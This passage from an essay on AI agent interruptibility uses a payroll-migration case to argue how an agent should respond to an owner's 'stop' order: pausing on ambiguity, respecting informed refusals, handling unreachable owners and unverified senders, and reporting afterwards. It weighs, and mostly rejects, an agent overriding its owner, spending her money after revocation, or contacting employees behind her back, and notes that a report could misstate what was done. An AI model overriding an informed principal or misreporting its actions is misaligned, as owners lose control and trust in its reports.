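If the owner writes "wait, what is this?" instead of "stop", she may want to end the transfer, or she may have forgotten that she asked for it. The agent should stop taking new steps and answer her question. OpenAI tells its models to be cautious when a user's goals are unclear, and to minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. A pause does almost no harm until five o'clock, so supporters of all four answers can agree on it. If she has said nothing more by five to five, it would be reckless for the agent to sign a year's contract when she has just asked what is going on, even if she arguably never withdrew her permission. Reopening the old account gets the staff paid and leaves the decision to her.

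Suppose the agent explains what would be lost by stopping, and the owner replies, "I know. Stop." If the loss is only hers, such as a £2,000 discount that expires today, the agent should stop without asking again, which would put pressure on her. It has no reason to think she has misunderstood, and she doesn't have to explain herself. OpenAI allows a model to push back politely but expects it to respect the user's final decision.

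The case is harder if the loss falls on her employees. One argument for overriding her is that the loss isn't hers to accept, and £100 is little compared with forty people's rent. But she owes them the wages, and she may be planning to pay them directly from the firm's bank account. If the agent reopened the account, it would also be spending her money after she had revoked its authority to do so. And if agents could override an informed owner whenever they calculated that it was better, the owner couldn't stop them when they calculated wrongly.

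The agent should therefore tell the owner plainly that her staff will be paid late, and then stop. It should not write to the employees without her knowledge. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, and Askell and colleagues prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic independent action. The employees remain as dependent on the owner as before, and a human payroll clerk might at least have warned a colleague. The answer might be different if lives were at stake. A hospital should not let an agent control its oxygen supply unless somebody is ready to take over when the agent stops.

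If the owner writes "stop" and then can't be reached, the agent should try her again and contact anyone she has named as a deputy. If there is no plan and no reply by ten to five, it should reopen the old account and do nothing else. Similarly, a car whose driver doesn't respond comes to a stop rather than continuing to her destination. The owner's silence the next day would not be permission to resume the transfer.

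The agent may also be unsure who sent the message. Askell and colleagues say that Claude can be less wary of an unverified instruction if it asks for more caution. That usually makes sense, but here a malicious stranger could do real damage by writing "stop" just after the old account had closed. The agent should pause and check with the owner through a channel it already knows is hers.

### Before the start

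The agent made its worst mistake before the owner wrote anything, when it closed the old account first. It could have set up the new account, tested it with a trial run and then closed the old one. The firm might have paid both providers for a month, but it would have had a working payroll throughout, and the agent could easily have stopped when told to.

An agent can't always leave every irreversible step until the end. In the better order, the firm has to sign the year's contract before the old account closes. The agent should therefore warn the owner, immediately before it signs, that she can't get out of the contract afterwards. Sometimes the agent can replace an irreversible step with a reversible one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead so that the user can recover them.

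If the agent must leave the firm without a payroll account for an hour, it should choose an hour when the owner is available and payday is weeks away. It should tell her in advance when the hour will begin and end, so she can raise any doubts first.

How an agent should prepare depends on which of the four answers it follows. An agent that will stop at once, whatever the consequences, should do only tasks that are always safe to leave, unless someone is standing by to take over. One that will go to the nearest safe stopping point needs to know where those points are and how long it takes to reach them. One that will continue only when stopping is likely to cause serious harm has to find out beforehand who could be hurt and by when. One that will follow a plan needs the owner's real agreement to it, and probably the name of a deputy.

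### After the stop

Once the agent has stopped, it owes the owner an account of what is unfinished. In the payroll case it might write: "I reopened the old account at 4.52, after you told me to stop, because I couldn't reach you and the bank's deadline was five o'clock. That cost £100. Tomorrow's wages are scheduled. I have not signed the new contract. The new provider already has your employees' bank details, and I have not asked it to delete them."

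The report separates what the agent did after the order from what it did before, so the owner can question it. It also mentions the bank details, which she might otherwise overlook because the payroll seems back to normal. If the agent had delegated any of the work to other agents, it should confirm that they have stopped too.

The agent may offer to resume, but it shouldn't argue for it. Before the owner agrees, she needs to know what has changed, such as the £100 fee and whether the new provider's price still stands. She should also be able to check the agent's report against a record the software kept automatically, since an agent that misjudged the deadline could get it wrong again in the report.
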